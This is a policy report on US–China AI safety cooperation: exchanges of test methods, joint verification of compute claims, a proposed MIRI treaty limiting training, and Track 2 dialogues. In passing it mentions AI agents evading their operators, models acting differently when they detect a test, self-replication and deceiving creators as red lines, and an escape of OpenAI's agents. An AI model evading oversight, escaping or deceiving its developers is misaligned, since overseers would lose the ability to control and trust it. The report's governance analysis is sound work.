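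An exchange could begin with documents both sides have already published. Officials would pick one danger, such as an AI agent evading its operator, and explain what they test for and what result would worry them. Testers in each country could then run the same harmless exercise on their own models and compare the results in broad terms, without needing to hand over a model or its answers.

Some evidence suggests that such a comparison could work. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. Testers in the two countries can therefore reach similar conclusions even without a formal exchange.

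#### Which topics are safe to share

Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but there is no agreed scale for measuring safety this way, so officials would mostly rely on judgement. Where technical details are too risky to share, Sheehan advises moving to broader testing approaches.

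Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess four areas of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each area, they ask whether working together would advance dangerous abilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Less difficult |
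| Verification | Proving how much computing a developer used | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or someone plants a hidden flaw | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests, or a shared computing centre | A rival uses it to build stronger models | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Measuring a model's skill at cyberattacks | The method reveals secrets or helps a rival get more out of its model | More difficult |

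Sharing evaluation methods is risky partly because of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of adding "think step by step" to a question. This made models much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A tester who shared a new trick like this could help a rival improve its models.

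Some topics can be safe to discuss even within a difficult area. The two governments could discuss how to detect false or biased answers without revealing military secrets. They could also compare ways of testing the systems that monitor an agent, which Bucknall and colleagues consider safer than testing the agent itself.

This creates a problem for the topics experts most want to discuss. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 subjects for US–China talks by importance and by the chance of progress. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and the other six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. The highest combined scores went to chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and the nuclear risks the two governments had already discussed. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also recommends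 starting with misuse by non-state actors, especially in cyberattacks and biology.

Neither government wants terrorists to get a biological weapon, but tests of whether an AI model could help them get one contain some of the most sensitive information in the field. Officials could avoid revealing that information by comparing safeguards instead of test questions. They might discuss which kinds of request a model should refuse, how to vet customers who need help with dangerous biology for legitimate work, and when to delay the release of open weights.

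Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, and Concordia AI have drafted a framework for releasing open-weight models that could serve as a starting point. It sorts models into three zones: developers can release green models in full, should release yellow models in stages or limit them to approved researchers, and should hold back red models for review. Lee and Hedlin describe the framework as a possible template for China. American developers of open models could comment on it without revealing anything about their own models.

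The former officials in Kimmel's survey gave only two subjects more than a 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Hospitals in both countries run much of the same free software, so one repair could protect both. But if American testers told their Chinese counterparts about a flaw before a repair was ready, China could use it in an attack. Kimmel recruited a small sample through personal contacts and referrals, so the estimates are a rough guide at best.

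#### What the exchange could achieve

Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other, but he thinks talking can help each side judge whether the other's officials understand a danger and have worked on protecting against it. For example, a Chinese tester who can explain why a model behaves differently when it detects a test has probably studied the problem. The Americans would learn something from that explanation about China's ability to act, but much less about whether it will act.

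The two countries could learn from each other. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese regulators have several years' experience of registering models and updating technical standards. Sheehan thinks the US government could study these processes without copying China's censorship.

The exchange might also fail without anyone noticing, if officials only swap public documents. A useful measure of success would be whether a tester in either country changed a procedure because of something the other side explained.

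### Researching verification together

Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true, such as a developer's claim that it trained a model on particular data or used less than a certain amount of computing power. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can research such checks together with relatively little risk, because the aim is to confirm a country's claims, not to find new abilities.

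The Cold War offers encouraging precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on ways to measure each other's nuclear tests, which helped arms control. In the early 1960s, the Americans also shared basic designs for locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. They could explain the locks without revealing how their bombs worked, and both countries were safer if neither fired a weapon by accident.

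Under one proposed check for undeclared AI training runs, an auditor sends a difficult puzzle without warning to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. An idle chip can solve the puzzle in time, so one that doesn't may be working on an undeclared run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the test shows only whether a chip is in use, not what it is calculating.

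Joint development has its own danger, because a researcher from either country could hide a way to cheat in what they build. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. Publication would help with software, but checking the physical design of a chip is much harder, and each government wants to keep the details of its chips from the other.

The two governments could build on existing research ties. Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Scientists from both countries could therefore test verification methods on small, harmless models before their governments agreed on any limits that needed checking.

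### Limiting development

#### How the proposed treaty would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes the most demanding option. MIRI warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards machines much smarter than people, possibly for decades, while everyone keeps using existing AI.

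The proposed treaty limits training by counting the arithmetic operations it uses:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** nobody may train the model.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** coalition authorities must approve and monitor the training.
- **Below 10²²:** no permission is needed.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

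To enforce the limits, governments would first find the chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and their own intelligence. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored building. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need regular physical access, but the coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant monitors on the chips.

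Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²², the level below which no monitoring applies, in a little more than four years.

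For this reason the treaty would also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

They don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so their plan starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds limits as political support grows. Incident warnings and joint work on verification would fit the early stages, even for governments that don't intend to go further.

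#### Would the verification work?

Verification may be feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. A secret training centre would also use a lot of electricity and need skilled staff, any of whom might reveal it.

The monitoring plan faces at least three serious objections. China is building its own chip industry, so American sales records will reveal less each year. Developers are also getting more from models by letting them compute for longer when answering, which a limit on training doesn't cover. And inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may learn about its security measures, a problem Bucknall and colleagues also raise. Scher and colleagues accept that leaks are a drawback, and that changes in how developers build AI could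 weaken the agreement if governments delay.

China would face the additional difficulty of having to declare all its advanced chips, probably including some that companies had obtained in breach of American export rules. Beijing would want Washington to promise not to punish those companies, and such a promise would be unpopular in Congress.

#### Would either government agree?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. In return, it would get assurance that China had stopped too. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. China would give up its chance of overtaking the United States, but it would no longer risk falling much further behind.

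This exchange appeals only to leaders who think continued development could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. They also write that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree. Nothing in the agreements since then suggests this has changed.

Kimmel doubts that Beijing would see such a treaty as fair. It might suspect a hidden attempt to contain China. It also appears to be expanding its nuclear arsenal towards parity with the United States before negotiating limits, and if it takes the same approach to AI, it will want to catch up first. Kimmel notes that a 2015 US–China agreement against commercial cyber theft failed partly because it depended on each side's "intent". A limit on chips or training operations would at least be easier to measure.

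Belfield proposes a different incentive. An international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. China would then have a direct reason to accept inspection. But the agency would develop from the network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined, and access to imported chips would matter less to China as its own chips improved.

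Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety measures because he thinks a government that acts only to win a concession will do half-hearted work. This is a strong objection to trading chips for better tests, since the quality of a test depends on the tester's effort. It is a weaker objection to trading them for a limit on training, because an inspector can count chips even if their owner is unenthusiastic about the limit.

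Enforcement could also cause the treaty to fail. Coalition members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go on to disrupt a project that broke the rules. A Chinese official might read that as permission for the United States to sabotage Chinese data centres, and an American official might fear the same from China.

The two governments could also take milder steps. Chris McGuire doubts that the present relationship can support much, but he has written that talks should aim for some limits on China's development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disagrees with that approach and focuses on reducing shared risks. Even modest limits would need much of the same verification, so the technical research is worth doing whichever view prevails.

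### What Track 2 talks have contributed

Unofficial talks covered many of these subjects while the governments weren't discussing them. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. A writer in China-US Focus argues that scientists can make the subject less political by focusing on benchmarks and testing procedures.

The best-known series on extreme risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell convened it with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University. Participants have met four times and issued a joint statement each time:

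- **Ditchley Park, Britain, October 2023.** They asked governments to register the most capable models and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** They proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their creators.
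- **Venice, September 2024.** They called for international emergency preparations, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** They asked for red lines that outsiders could check and for assurances of safety before release.

These statements show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific dangers. But the statements are not binding, and the participants already took those dangers seriously, so agreement between Bengio and Yao is weak evidence of what a trade negotiator or a general would accept.

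Indirect evidence suggests that the ideas reached officials. Yao and other participants later became prominent in CnAISDA, which proposed red lines and early warning in the document it circulated in Paris. The Chinese negotiators' reported agenda for November also included deciding which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control, which is close to the purpose of the Beijing red lines.

But neither government's September announcement credits the dialogues. The incident channel resembles the emergency preparations proposed in Venice, but the escape of OpenAI's agents two months before the announcement is a simpler explanation for it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as a reason to study verification, but this isn't independent evidence of the dialogues' influence. Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did Siddiqui, who works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

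In Kimmel's survey, people working on AI safety or in Track 2 talks were more optimistic about nearly every subject than former officials, who had seen many dialogues with China collapse. This difference suggests why the ideas may have trouble reaching governments. Kimmel recommends that Washington ask companies, scientists and safety organisations for public comments before the next round, as it did when setting up the Board of Trade.
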